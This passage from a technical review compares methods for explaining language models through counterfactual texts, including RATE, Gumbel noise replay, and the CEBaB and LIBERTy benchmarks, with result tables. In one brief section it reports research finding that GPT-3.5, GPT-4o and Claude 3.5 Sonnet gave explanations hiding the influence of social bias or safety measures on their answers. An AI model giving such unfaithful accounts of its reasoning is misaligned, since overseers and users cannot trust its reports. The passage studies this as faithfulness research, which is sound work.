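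The typo test suits RATE well because an error that GPT-4o makes almost every time automatically meets the first assumption. Errors that depend on the direction of the rewrite do not cancel. If making a response more helpful also makes it longer, and making it less helpful makes it shorter, the difference in length remains in the comparison. "Gosh" also remains, because it appears only when the new author is a farmer. RATE also can't restore consequences that the rewrite leaves out, such as a change in an applicant's degree.

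RATE is also less suitable for estimating effects on individual texts. It compares two texts that both have the rewriting model's style, so if the explained model reacts to a concept differently in polished prose, the estimate won't apply to the original text. And where rewriting errors vary randomly, a single comparison contains two errors instead of one.

### Replaying the sampling noise

A language model prompted to change only one concept in a text may change other things too. Another approach is to control the random choices in the model's sampling. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model as a structural causal model whose noise terms are these random choices.

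At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and samples a token with probabilities that depend on the scores. One way to do this is to add random noise to each logit and take the token with the highest total:

$$w_t = \arg\max_{w}\,\big[\ell(w \mid w_{<t}) + U_t(w)\big]$$

Here ℓ is the logit given the text so far. If the noise terms *U* are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, this gives exactly the model's usual probabilities. Fixing the noise determines the whole text.

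Suppose the logits are 1.0 for "he" and 0.8 for "she", and the noise terms are 0.1 and 0.6. The totals are 1.1 and 1.4, so the model writes "she". An intervention that adds 0.5 to the logit for "he" raises its total to 1.6, so with the same noise the model would have written "he". If the noise for "she" had been 1.5, the model would have written "she" with or without the intervention. Sampling again with new noise would show only how often the altered model writes each word, not what it would have written in this text.

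The noise terms behind an existing text are unknown, so Ravfogel and colleagues sample ones that would have led the model to write exactly that text, then reuse them after the intervention. They used this method to study edits to GPT2-XL and Llama 3 8B, including steering activations and changing stored knowledge. The edits had unintended side effects. For example, interventions aimed at gender also changed unrelated completions, which adds to the doubts about erasure.

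The method gives a counterfactual for the language model that produced the text. A person's job application has no such noise terms, so a language model has to stand in for the person. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) does this with student writing, recovering noise from a reference text and using it to control how closely a new text resembles the reference. This can preserve wording, but it does not provide facts about the author, such as whether she would have had a different degree if she had been a man.

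Beckers (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, objects that the method answers a narrower question than it appears to. A language model's logits determine the probabilities of its outputs, but not how the computer samples from them. Different sampling procedures can give identical probabilities for every prompt and still imply different answers about what the model would have written in a particular case. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge this and defend the Gumbel version by its precedents in research on human choice. Beckers argues that we should treat the sampling as truly random. If we do, we can find out what a model might have written in response to another prompt by running it on that prompt, and the original output is irrelevant.

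Reusing Gumbel noise favours outputs close to the original. Beckers gives the example of a model that is equally likely to pick any number from 1 to 1,000 under either of two prompts. If the model picked 1 under the first prompt, requiring closeness means it would certainly have picked 1 under the second, whereas on Beckers's account the chance is 1 in 1,000.

The Gumbel version also adds constraints beyond closeness. Suppose the probabilities of answers A, B and C are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 under one prompt and 0.4, 0 and 0.6 under another. The model answered B to the first prompt, but B is impossible under the second. Running the model afresh on the second prompt would give A with probability 0.40 and C with 0.60, but the Gumbel method gives 0.35 and 0.65. Beckers points out that nothing in the original answer justifies this shift towards C.

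The choice makes no difference to average effects. Averaged over all the answers the model might have given to the first prompt, the Gumbel method also gives 0.40 and 0.60. The choice does matter for individual effects. In the explainer's first step, generating the counterfactual text, the analyst wants unrelated wording to stay the same, so a preference for closeness is useful, although the exact result depends on the chosen noise. In the second step, measuring the explained model's response, the same preference could hide a change, which is the danger Beckers sees for explanations. It is safer to compare the model's output probabilities for the two texts, or to estimate them from repeated samples.

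### Checking models' explanations of themselves

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) used repeated samples in this way to test whether language models' explanations mention the concepts that influence their answers. In one example, GPT-3.5 had to choose between two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman with different skills. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When Matton and colleagues swapped the genders and left everything else the same, it chose the younger candidate, now a man, 30% of the time. GPT-3.5's explanations often mentioned age and skills but never gender.

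To do this for whole datasets, they have a second language model list the concepts in each question, suggest other values, and rewrite the question with one concept changed or removed. For each concept, they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the distribution of answers changes. The divergence is 0 when two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. For the gender swap, it is 0.42. They then correlate these effects with how often the model's explanations cite each concept. A high correlation means that the explanations tend to cite the concepts with larger effects on the answers.

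Sampling many answers to every rewritten question takes a lot of compute, so Matton and colleagues fit one statistical model to the whole dataset. They assume that concepts of the same kind, such as demographic ones, have effects of similar size, though possibly in different directions. This makes estimates from small samples more stable, but it could understate the effect in an unusual case, such as a single question where gender matters a lot.

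In tests of GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on questions about social bias, some of the models' explanations concealed the influence of social bias, and others concealed the influence of the models' safety measures. On medical questions, some explanations were misleading about which evidence had influenced the answer.

The method assumes that each concept can change without affecting the others, so it estimates direct effects. These suit the purpose, because an explanation of an answer should refer to what was in the question. But the method depends on rewrites that change only the intended concept. The divergence can't be negative, so the effects of unintended changes don't cancel in the average, even when they push the answers in opposite directions on different questions. Such changes could make an irrelevant concept look influential, and an explanation that rightly omitted it look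 unfaithful.

A model can also write counterfactuals for its own answers. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) tested seven models, with between 7 and 70 billion parameters, on questions from six datasets. Each model answered a question, revised the question so that its own answer would become a given target, and then answered the revised version. This reverses the usual procedure by fixing the target output and letting the model choose what to change. It therefore tests whether a model can predict its own behaviour, and does not measure the effect of a chosen concept.

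A 70-billion-parameter Llama model correctly solved a problem about the final weight of a box of sweets, which was 16 pounds. When asked to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25, the model changed the initial weight from 2 pounds to 3. The correct answer to the revised problem is 22, but the model answered 26. An initial weight of 3.5 pounds would have given 25.

Most of the models nearly always produced a revised question. On most tasks the revision usually led to the target answer, but on the mathematics problems it did so less than 10% of the time for most models. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better at mathematics.

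The same study found that when one model both rewrote a text and answered from it, the answers often changed if the earlier steps, including the request for a particular target, were still in the model's context. On a task of predicting from census data whether someone earns over $50,000, a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model gave the target answer for 53% of the revised descriptions without the earlier steps in context and for 99% with them. An analyst should therefore run the explained model on each rewrite in a fresh context, or the measured effect may include the model's response to the rewriting instructions.

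## Scores against human-edited restaurant reviews

CEBaB was the main test of concept-based explainers in 2022 and 2023. In 2022, a simple form of matching outperformed attribution and erasure, and in 2023, counterfactual generation outperformed every form of matching by a wide margin. Results on LIBERTy, where matching did better than generation in 2026, have since superseded these.

### How people edited the reviews

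Abraham and colleagues started with 2,299 reviews of 1,084 restaurants from the booking site OpenTable. They gave crowdworkers a review and told them whether to make one aspect of the meal (food, service, ambiance or noise) good, make it bad or hide the reviewer's opinion of it. The workers had to keep everything else the same. These edits brought the collection to 15,089 texts.

Five people then labelled each aspect of each text as positive, negative or impossible to tell, and five people rated the whole text from one to five stars. The majority label matched the worker's goal for 99% of the edits, and a majority agreed on the star rating for 88% of the texts. If any version of a review lacked a majority, all its versions went into the training data, so the test set contains only reviews on which most readers agreed.

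To compute a reference effect, Abraham and colleagues take two versions of a review whose labels differ in only one aspect, run the model being explained on both, and subtract one output from the other. BERT's average effects range from 1.90 stars, for changing the food from bad to good, to 0.23 stars, for removing praise of the noise level. BERT's training data contained only one version of each review, because a model trained on several versions could learn the effects directly from the edits.

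### What an edit measures

Because the worker keeps the other aspects fixed, the reference is the effect of changing one aspect alone. In CEBaB's causal graph no aspect influences another, so this is both the direct and the total effect. In a real restaurant, a rude waiter might make a guest think less of the food too, but a review edited to criticize the service would keep its original praise of the food. CEBaB therefore does not test whether an explainer can account for the effects of changing one aspect on the others.

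In about 61% of CEBaB's edit pairs, one of the two texts gives no opinion on the aspect being edited. For these pairs, the reference measures the effect of commenting on the aspect, which is different from the effect of a change in the dining experience. The guest may have had the same noisy dinner in both cases and mentioned the noise in only one review.

Some edits also change more than the chosen aspect. One version of a review reads "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!", which most labellers took as a complaint about the ambiance. A worker told to hide the opinion of the ambiance wrote "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" Readers gave the first text one star and the second five, a difference of four stars, but removing a complaint about ambiance raises the rating by only 0.91 stars on average. An explainer that removed the complaint and changed nothing else would look wrong on this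 pair.

Two workers given the same review and the same goal also write different texts. CEBaB contains 176 such pairs of edits, and in most pairs, readers' ratings of the two edits differ by no more than one star. This suggests that large errors are uncommon, but one star is as large as many of the effects that CEBaB measures.

### The 2022 comparison

Abraham and colleagues scored Approx, TCAV, ConceptSHAP, INLP and CausaLM on CEBaB. They added two methods that need only concept labels and the explained model's outputs. LEACE did not exist yet, so INLP is the closest method to it in these results.

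Conditional expectation (ConExp), Goyal and colleagues' plain difference in averages, gives every review the same estimate. If restaurants with good service also tend to have good food, its estimate for service includes part of the effect of food.

S-Learner, a method from the literature on treatment effects, corrects for this. It fits a logistic regression that predicts the explained model's output from the labels of all four aspects. To explain a review, it takes a classifier's predicted labels for that review, changes one, and takes the difference between the regression's predictions before and after the change. For the lobster review, it would compare bad service with good service while keeping good food and good decor fixed. Reviews with the same four labels still get the same estimate, even if their wording differs.

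The table gives the errors in explaining BERT's five-star predictions. The last column is the mean of the three distances, which Toker and colleagues later used as their error distance. The random guess is the difference between two random probability vectors.

| Explainer | What it knows about the change | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approx | New value, predicted labels of all aspects | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
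| S-Learner | New value, predicted labels of all aspects | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| INLP | Aspect only | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| ConExp | Old and new value | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| CausaLM | Aspect only | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| TCAV | Aspect only | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Random guess | Nothing | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| ConceptSHAP | Aspect only | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 | 0.97 |

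Approx has the lowest mean error, but its lead over S-Learner is small and depends on which model is being explained. Approx also does better on RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained relative of BERT (0.63 against 0.67). S-Learner does better on GPT-2 (0.53 against 0.57) and on an LSTM, an older kind of neural network (0.63 against 0.67). S-Learner has lower L2 errors, probably because its estimates are averages over many reviews and a single badly matched review can be very far off.

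INLP ties with Approx on cosine distance, because the gap of 0.02 is within the variation between training runs. INLP's estimates of the size of effects are much worse than Approx's, and worse even than the random guess. On GPT-2, the two methods no longer tie on cosine distance, because INLP's is 1.00, the same as the random guess.

TCAV's L2 error of 0.82 is close to its norm difference of 0.78. Since the direction of its estimates is no better than random, the two distances can be this close only if most of the estimates or most of the true effects are tiny. BERT's ratings move far enough that it is probably the estimates that are tiny. An explainer that always returned zero would therefore have had about the same L2 error, roughly 0.8, and only S-Learner clearly does better on this measure.

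### How much the methods knew

The comparison is uneven because Approx and S-Learner are given the aspect's new value and use predicted labels for the other aspects, while TCAV and ConceptSHAP get neither. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge this and use it to explain part of the ranking.

INLP and CausaLM don't use the new value either, since they can only remove a concept. The new value decides the direction of the rating change only when the original review does not mention the aspect. If the review contains a complaint, for example, removing it should raise the rating, and so should replacing it with praise. CausaLM did worse than INLP on direction. Abraham and colleagues suggest that this is because CausaLM trains a new model, while INLP edits the activations of the original one.

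Later results from Gat and colleagues suggest that a method can do well here while using little information about the review. They tested random matching, which picks any review with the target value and ignores everything else about it. Its mean error on BERT was 0.69, which would have put it third in the table, ahead of INLP. The two sets of results come from separately trained models, but they are roughly comparable because Approx scored almost the same in both (0.62 and 0.61).

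Random matching benefits from using the target value and from the way cosine distance works. Suppose BERT assigns all its probability to four stars for the original review, five for the edited one, and two for a random review with good service but terrible food. The reference effect is then −1 for four stars and +1 for five, and the estimate is −1 for four stars and +1 for two. Both vectors subtract BERT's output on the original review, so they share the −1 for four stars. That shared entry alone brings the cosine distance to 0.5, halfway between perfect and random, even though the estimate implies that better service lowers the rating by two stars.

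Approx has the same advantage, and in Gat and colleagues' tests on BERT its cosine distance is 0.58, only slightly better than the 0.62 for random matching. TCAV and ConceptSHAP return slopes and shares, which do not contain that common term. Their poor scores are evidence against using them to predict individual effects, but the gap between their scores and Approx's is much larger than the improvement from careful matching.

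### Causal proxy models

In *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, Wu, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022) trained explainers on CEBaB's edited reviews, which none of the methods in the 2022 comparison had learned from. A causal proxy model is a second neural network that learns to copy the explained model's outputs on both ordinary and counterfactual reviews.

The simpler version adds an extra token to the vocabulary for each change, for instance one for "service becomes positive". Training has two objectives:

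1. Given a review alone, the proxy should produce the explained model's output on that review.
2. Given the review followed by the token, it should produce the explained model's output on the edited review.

After training, the proxy no longer needs edited reviews. The analyst adds the token to a new review and reads off the predicted output.

The other version reserves part of the proxy's internal vector for each concept. During training, the proxy receives the original review, but the part reserved for service takes the values it would have for a different review with good service. The proxy must then produce the explained model's output on the edited text. Only the swapped values indicate that the service has changed, so the proxy has to store information about service in that part of the vector. Unlike the models whose activations were edited in the methods discussed earlier, the proxy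 is trained to keep its concepts separate.

Wu and colleagues took 19,684 training pairs from human edits. For datasets without such edits, they also paired each review with real reviews that had the target value and agreed on the other aspects. This kind of matching, which Approx also uses, gave 74,574 pairs. Because many different reviews can be paired with one original, the loss is lowest when the proxy returns the average of the explained model's outputs on those reviews. Training therefore has much the same effect as averaging over many matches.

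Wu and colleagues reported state-of-the-art results on CEBaB for both versions, with either source of pairs. When the proxy trains on human edits, the comparison with earlier methods is uneven, since those methods had none. Gat and colleagues object that every explained model needs its own proxy. They left proxies out of their 2023 tests, so those tests don't show whether a proxy or a rewriting model does better.

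A proxy's estimates describe the original model only as far as the proxy copies it accurately. Wu and colleagues found that their best proxies predicted ratings about as well as the original model, and they suggest deploying the proxy in its place. The explanation would then apply to the model in use, but this does not help an auditor who has to assess a model that somebody else has already deployed.

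### The 2023 comparison

Gat and colleagues used CEBaB to compare generation with matching. They explained the predictions of five models: DistilBERT, BERT and RoBERTa, which were trained on the reviews, and two sizes of Meta's Llama 2, which rated reviews from a prompt without further training. They averaged the errors over 24 changes, six for each aspect. The table shows the mean of the three distances over the five models, using either one or ten matches or rewrites per review.

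| Explainer | One | Ten |
|---|---|---|
| Generation, T5 trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Generation, ChatGPT with three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Generation, ChatGPT with an instruction only | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Matching, causal embedding | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Matching, Approx | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Matching, pretrained RoBERTa | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Matching, Sentence Transformer | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Matching, Sentence Transformer tuned on star ratings | 0.66 | 0.53 |
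| Matching, random | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Matching, propensity score | 0.70 | 0.57 |

All three generators beat all the matching methods on every distance measure and for every explained model. ChatGPT did nearly as well as T5 with only an instruction, so the result does not depend on the human edits that T5 learned from. On BERT, ChatGPT's mean error with that instruction was 0.36, about half of what INLP scored in 2022.

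Using ten matches or rewrites instead of one helped the weak methods most. Random matching improved by 0.12 and the causal embedding by 0.06, so the gap between them shrank from 0.14 to 0.08. Ten random matches were almost as good as one match from the causal embedding, which Gat and colleagues had trained for matching. Generation improved by only 0.02 to 0.04, probably because rewrites of the same review are similar and share many of their errors.

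With the human-written counterfactuals added to the pool, the causal embedding's mean error with one match was 0.09, lower than any generator's. Gat and colleagues take this as a sign that matching could become the best approach, though they note that nobody has such texts in practice. But the added texts define the reference effects, so an explainer that always found the right one would have zero error.

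CEBaB also suits generation unusually well. The workers who wrote the reference texts and the language models that wrote the rewrites had almost the same task, which was to change one aspect of a review and leave the rest alone. Both kinds of text keep most of the original's wording, while a matched review was written by a different guest about a different meal. The low errors are good evidence that ChatGPT can imitate a human editor on short reviews, but weaker evidence that it can produce the review a guest would have written if their experience had been different.

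Even a perfect imitation of a human editor would not score zero, because two editors rarely write the same text. Abraham and colleagues compared readers' ratings of the two editors' versions, but not the explained models' outputs on them, so their figures don't show how much of the remaining 0.28 comes from bad rewrites and how much from ordinary differences between editors.

### Tweets rewritten by GPT-4

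To check their results on a second task, Gat and colleagues built a dataset of 4,000 tweets about abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism and Hillary Clinton. The models being explained predict whether a tweet supports its subject, opposes it or is neutral. The concepts are the writer's age, gender and job. GPT-4 rewrote 70% of the tweets to fit a randomly assigned writer, such as a teenage girl or an elderly farmer, and then wrote the reference counterfactuals for the 500 test tweets.

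Jobs were deliberately assigned unevenly, so that about 52% of the tweets by professors had originally supported their subject, against 8% of those by farmers. A model trained on the original labels could therefore learn to use the writer's job. Gat and colleagues found that the concepts affected this model more strongly than a second model, which was trained on new labels that GPT-4 gave the rewritten tweets. GPT-4 labeled 65% of the tweets neutral, up from 26% in the original labels, which weakened the correlation between job and label and so reduced the concepts' effects.

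They made matching harder by allowing only tweets on other subjects into the pool, so that a tweet about feminism might have to be matched with one about climate change. The generator was ChatGPT, with an instruction and no examples. Averaged over both models and over one and ten matches or rewrites, its error was 0.39. The causal embedding scored 0.59, Approx 0.62 and random matching 0.66. (The paper prints 0.66 for Approx too, but the twelve distances it lists for Approx average 0.62.)

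Gat and colleagues take this as confirmation of their CEBaB results, but note that a language model also wrote the references. I think this caveat is serious, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 come from the same company and may share clichés about how farmers write. If they do, ChatGPT gets a better score for reproducing those clichés.

Generation's win also looks less impressive when the distances are considered separately, because most of its advantage came from the size of the effects. It was only somewhat better at finding their direction. With one rewrite, its cosine distances were 0.74 for the model with the new labels and 0.65 for the other, compared with 0.84 and 0.74 for the causal embedding. Where the true effects are small, a rewrite that hardly changes the tweet will get the size nearly right even if it misses the concept, while a matched tweet about another subject can change the model's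 output a lot.

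## Scores against counterfactuals from a known causal model

Unlike CEBaB, LIBERTy takes its reference effects from causal models its designers fully specified, so equations determine the consequences of each change rather than a human editor's judgement. Toker and colleagues released it in January 2026 and published it that July in *Findings of ACL 2026*. Matching did best on this benchmark, and counterfactual generation fell to about the level of erasure.

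### How LIBERTy produces a pair of texts

LIBERTy has three datasets, each with its own SCM: the job applications, interviews between a nurse and a human-resources officer, and forum posts by patients. The models being explained rate the applicants, predict whether the nurse will experience verbal violence, physical violence or no violence at work, and diagnose the patient with migraine, sinusitis or influenza. Toker and colleagues adapted the nurses' causal graph from a 2004 study of nurses in Minnesota and based the patients' graph on known links between diseases and symptoms.

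GPT-4o writes each text to express concept values drawn from the equations. It is given the values but not the causal graph. Its sampling would normally add unrecorded noise, so its temperature is set to zero, which makes it pick the most likely token every time. On its own, this would give only one text for each combination of values, and the texts would all sound alike.

They therefore add two recorded inputs, a persona and a template. For the nurses, a persona is three invented facts. A template combines an opening, a closing and one question per concept, each chosen from ten versions. With seven concepts, that allows a billion combinations, not counting the order of the questions.

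A counterfactual then takes Pearl's three steps:

1. **Abduction.** Find the noise terms behind the original text. LIBERTy has them on record, along with the persona and template.
2. **Action.** Set one concept to its new value.
3. **Prediction.** Recompute everything that depends on this concept, and have GPT-4o write a text from the new values with the same persona and template.

### One nurse, interviewed twice

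One of the published pairs begins with James, a 43-year-old African American man with ten years of experience. He is a licensed practical nurse, the lowest of three licences, and works in psychiatry. The intervention changes his gender. In the SCM, gender affects four other variables:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{licence} &= \text{round}(0.3\,\text{gender} + 0.3\,\text{race} + 0.2\,\text{age} + \varepsilon_L)\\
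\text{department} &= \text{round}(0.5\,\text{gender} + 0.4\,\text{race} + 0.4 + \varepsilon_D)\\
\text{seniority} &= \text{round}(0.4\,\text{age} + 0.1(\text{gender}+\text{race}) + 0.3(\text{years}+\text{licence}) + \varepsilon_S)\\
\text{violence} &= \text{round}(0.5(\text{gender}+\text{department}) - 0.2(\text{age}+\text{race}+\text{licence}+\text{years}+\text{seniority}) + 0.8 + \varepsilon_Y)
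\end{aligned}$$

James's codes are 1 for gender, 0 for race, 1 for age group and 1 for years of experience. A woman has a gender code of 0. The table shows each sum before the noise and the value in the published pair.

| Variable | James | The same nurse as a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | 0.5, practical nurse (0) | 0.2, practical nurse (0) |
| Department | 0.9, psychiatry (2) | 0.4, intensive care (1) |
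| Seniority | 0.8, experienced staff (1) | 0.7, experienced staff (1) |
| Violence | 1.7 | 0.7 |

James works in psychiatry, so his noise term for department must be between 0.6 and 1.6. If his gender were changed to female, he would move to intensive care if the term is below 1.1 and stay in psychiatry if it is above. The published counterfactual puts the nurse in intensive care, so the recorded term was below 1.1. The original interview doesn't show this, so an explainer given only the interview has to guess.

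If the noise term for violence has its average value of 0.3, James's sum is 2.0, which means physical violence. The woman's sum is 1.0, which means verbal violence. Half of the drop comes directly from gender and half from the change of department. The interviews do not mention violence, so the explained model has to predict the risk from the nurse's other characteristics.

The two interviews also differ in ways the equations do not require. James says he first trained as a registered nurse and then found his calling as a practical nurse, while the woman says she trained as a practical nurse to get into the field quickly. The interviewer asks some questions in a different order, and the woman is unnamed. In both interviews, the nurse took up Spanish after turning 40.

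### Data, models and human checks

Each dataset has 1,500 texts for training and testing the model being explained and 500 for building explainers. A separate test set has about three counterfactuals for each original, for a total of 1,317 pairs for the nurses, 932 for the patients and 998 for the job applicants. The texts average 311 to 351 words, much longer than a typical restaurant review.

Toker and colleagues tested explanations of five models. They fine-tuned DeBERTa, T5 and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 on each dataset's labels, and only prompted GPT-4o and an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1. The fine-tuned models classified 49% to 74% of the texts correctly, with three possible classes.

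Thirteen annotators checked samples of the data and found 94.2% of the concept values in the texts, but only 84.7% in the job applications. Toker and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o leaves socially sensitive details out of the applications. The reference effects therefore measure how a model reacts to a concept as GPT-4o expresses it, and GPT-4o sometimes hardly expresses it. The annotators also rated how plausible it was that the same person had written both texts in parallel worlds, giving the pairs an average of 4.44 out of 5.

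### Scores for individual texts

The table gives error distance (lower is better), then order-faithfulness (higher is better). Scores are averages over all five models, except those for LEACE.

| Explainer | Applicants | Patients | Nurses | All datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT Match | 0.35 / 0.72 | 0.36 / 0.75 | 0.32 / 0.76 | 0.34 / 0.74 |
| ConVecs | 0.47 / 0.66 | 0.44 / 0.70 | 0.40 / 0.73 | 0.44 / 0.69 |
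| Approx | 0.46 / 0.66 | 0.48 / 0.69 | 0.41 / 0.71 | 0.45 / 0.69 |
| ST Match | 0.50 / 0.62 | 0.46 / 0.69 | 0.51 / 0.63 | 0.49 / 0.65 |
| PT Match | 0.50 / 0.63 | 0.52 / 0.65 | 0.51 / 0.64 | 0.51 / 0.64 |
| Generation | 0.52 / 0.52 | 0.67 / 0.36 | 0.47 / 0.58 | 0.55 / 0.49 |
| LEACE | – | 0.65 / 0.46 | – | 0.65 / 0.46 |

The paper's detailed results list FT Match's order-faithfulness on the nurses as 0.84. This must be a mistake for 0.76, the average of the five model scores in that row.

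LEACE's overall score isn't comparable with the others, because Toker and colleagues ran it only on the patients and the three fine-tuned models. On those same three, generation averages 0.59 / 0.47, so the gap between the two methods is smaller than in the table. LEACE had a lower error than generation on T5 (0.46 against 0.54) and about the same error on DeBERTa. Its average is worse because its error on Qwen was 0.87, against 0.59 for generation.

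LIBERTy has no random matching baseline to show what a bad score looks like. An explainer that estimates zero effect for every change is a rough substitute, and its scores can be worked out from the published figures. Its L2 distance and norm difference both equal the length of the true effect vector. Its cosine distance is undefined, so we can treat it as 1, the score of a random guess.

Toker and colleagues report the sum of the absolute changes in the three class probabilities. Because the changes add up to zero, the length of the vector of changes is between 0.61 and 0.71 times that sum. The zero explainer would then have an error of about 0.58 on the nurses, 0.55 on the patients and 0.53 on the applicants.

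By this standard, generated counterfactuals are informative for nurses, barely informative for applicants and worse than returning zero for patients. LEACE is also worse than returning zero. PT Match, which scores 0.52 on the patients, is only slightly better.

### Ranking concepts across a dataset

Toker and colleagues also tested whether each method ranks concepts by their average effect on a model. They included ConceptSHAP only in this test.

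| Explainer | Nurses | Patients | Applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT Match | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| ConVecs | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Approx | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| ST Match | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| PT Match | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Generation | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| LEACE | – | 0.62 | – |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.45 |

A few of these printed averages differ from the means of their rows by up to 0.02, which is too little to matter here.

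ConceptSHAP scores below the chance level of 0.5 on every dataset. Its nine scores average 0.41, and nine independent random rankings would average 0.41 or less about one time in twenty. This is weak evidence that ConceptSHAP ranks concepts backwards, and there is no sign that it ranks them correctly. The three symptoms with the largest effects on DeBERTa's diagnoses were sensitivity to light, facial pain and dizziness. FT Match picked the same three, while ConceptSHAP picked dizziness, nasal congestion and weakness.

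LEACE did better than generation at this task, averaging 0.62 compared with 0.43 on the three models that both methods explained. However, LEACE's lead over chance is small for a test with 21 pairs of symptoms per model.

### Do missing consequences explain the reversal?

On CEBaB, generation had about half the error of the best matching method. Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal on LIBERTy to how each benchmark obtains its reference counterfactuals. People wrote CEBaB's references, and since people and language models both make small edits to a text, a model's rewrite resembles the reference. LIBERTy's references follow from an SCM that the rewriting model has never seen, and the model's edits reflect its own assumptions, while matches are drawn from texts the SCM generated.

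Mediators are the most obvious thing a rewriting model can miss. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) describes this problem in Matton and colleagues' counterfactuals, which can become inconsistent when one concept changes but correlated concepts do not. In LIBERTy, a rewrite that changes the nurse James to a woman but leaves her in psychiatry would miss half of the change in risk.

This is probably not the main reason, because generation did worst on the patients, whose SCM has hardly any mediators. In that SCM, the disease influences all seven symptoms, and the only arrows between symptoms run from sensitivity to light and from nasal congestion to headache. For the other five symptoms, the total and direct effects are the same. Even for sensitivity to light, a one-step increase adds only 0.3 to headache before rounding, so headache usually doesn't change.

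Matching has the same weakness, because Approx and ConVecs also try to keep the mediators fixed. Both still had lower errors than generation on all three datasets. Keeping the mediators fixed must reduce generation's accuracy to some extent on nurses and applicants, but it cannot explain matching's lower errors.

### Where generation lost

The averages hide large differences between the models. The table below shows the patient dataset separately. For the other two datasets, it separates the models trained on LIBERTy's labels from the two that were only prompted. The last two columns are averages of the published errors.

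| Explainer | Patients, all models | Nurses and applicants, fine-tuned models | Nurses and applicants, Llama and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT Match | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| ConVecs | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Approx | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| ST Match | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| PT Match | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Generation | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

In the last column, all six methods are within 0.07 of each other. Generation had the lowest error in explaining GPT-4o's ratings of applicants, at 0.43 against 0.50 for FT Match. LIBERTy's error distances alone therefore give someone auditing an off-the-shelf language model little reason to prefer matching, apart from the results on patients.

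In the middle column, the methods that use encoders trained on labels from the dataset (FT Match, ConVecs and Approx) have errors between 0.26 and 0.39, while those without such training (ST Match, PT Match and generation) have errors of 0.50 to 0.53. This partly supports Toker and colleagues' argument that a rewriting model fails because it has not seen data from the SCM. But the advantage of having seen the data largely disappears when the model being explained has not learned from that data.

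### The patients

Text length doesn't explain the problem with the rewrites of patients' posts, since the applicants' statements are just as long. The symptoms aren't hard for people to find either, because the annotators found every one they looked for. The concept classifiers were less accurate on patients (90.1%) than on applicants (94.4%) or nurses (about 96%), but matching methods that depend on these classifiers still did well, so classifier error doesn't seem to be the cause.

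Generated counterfactuals scored 0.10 on order-faithfulness when explaining Llama's diagnoses, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. This is probably because of ties, which usually count as failures and occur whenever Llama gives the same output for two rewrites of a post. If half of the untied comparisons were correct, about 80% of all comparisons would have been ties. Matching averages over three matches, so it produces fewer ties, which gives it an advantage on this measure.

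The rewrites must often have changed the diagnosis in the same way whichever symptom they were supposed to alter, unless the benchmark's code gives a zero estimate a cosine distance greater than 1. If the ties had the simplest cause, rewrites that left Llama's output unchanged, most of the estimates would be zero. Llama's error would then be close to 0.53, the error of an explainer that returns only zeros, but it was 0.78. For GPT-4o, the error was 0.79, compared with about 0.56 for the zero explainer.

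An unintended change common to all the rewrites could cause this pattern, and so could a fault in processing them. Toker and colleagues do not discuss it. Reber and colleagues' double rewriting would be a useful check, because a shift common to both rewrites cancels out when they are compared. Until someone inspects the rewrites, the patients' results are poor evidence about generated counterfactuals in general. Those results account for much of the method's low average.

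### Who wrote the texts, and how often

LIBERTy might also favour matching because GPT-4o wrote all the original texts, the matches and the references, while Google's Gemini-1.5-Pro wrote the rewrites. The three fine-tuned models were tuned only on GPT-4o's texts and might react differently to Gemini's phrasing. But a shared writer alone doesn't guarantee that matching will beat generation. ST Match and PT Match use the same pool of GPT-4o texts, yet they explained the fine-tuned models slightly worse than generation did on nurses and applicants.

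The references also differ from the originals in wording. GPT-4o writes each one from scratch, as the two interviews with James show, whereas CEBaB's editors kept most of the original review. This alone could reverse a ranking. Suppose a model's output depends partly on incidental wording, and this part has variance σ² and a correlation of ρ between a text and its reference counterfactual. A rewrite that keeps the original wording, and an average of three unrelated matches, then have errors with the following variances:

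$$\text{rewrite: } 2(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2 \qquad \text{three matches: } \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{3}\right)\sigma^2$$

ρ is close to 1 when a human editor preserves the wording, and the rewrite then has almost no error of this kind. If the reference is a new text and ρ is below ⅓, the rewrite has the larger error, even if it changes the concept perfectly.

The size of σ seems to vary a lot between models. T5's class probabilities for applicants changed by a total of only 0.066 when volunteering changed, including any reaction to new wording, so wording can't explain why generation's error for T5 on applicants was 0.49 and FT Match's was 0.26. Llama's predictions about nurses changed by between 0.208 and 0.227 whichever of the seven concepts changed, as one would expect if Llama were mostly reacting to the rewording.

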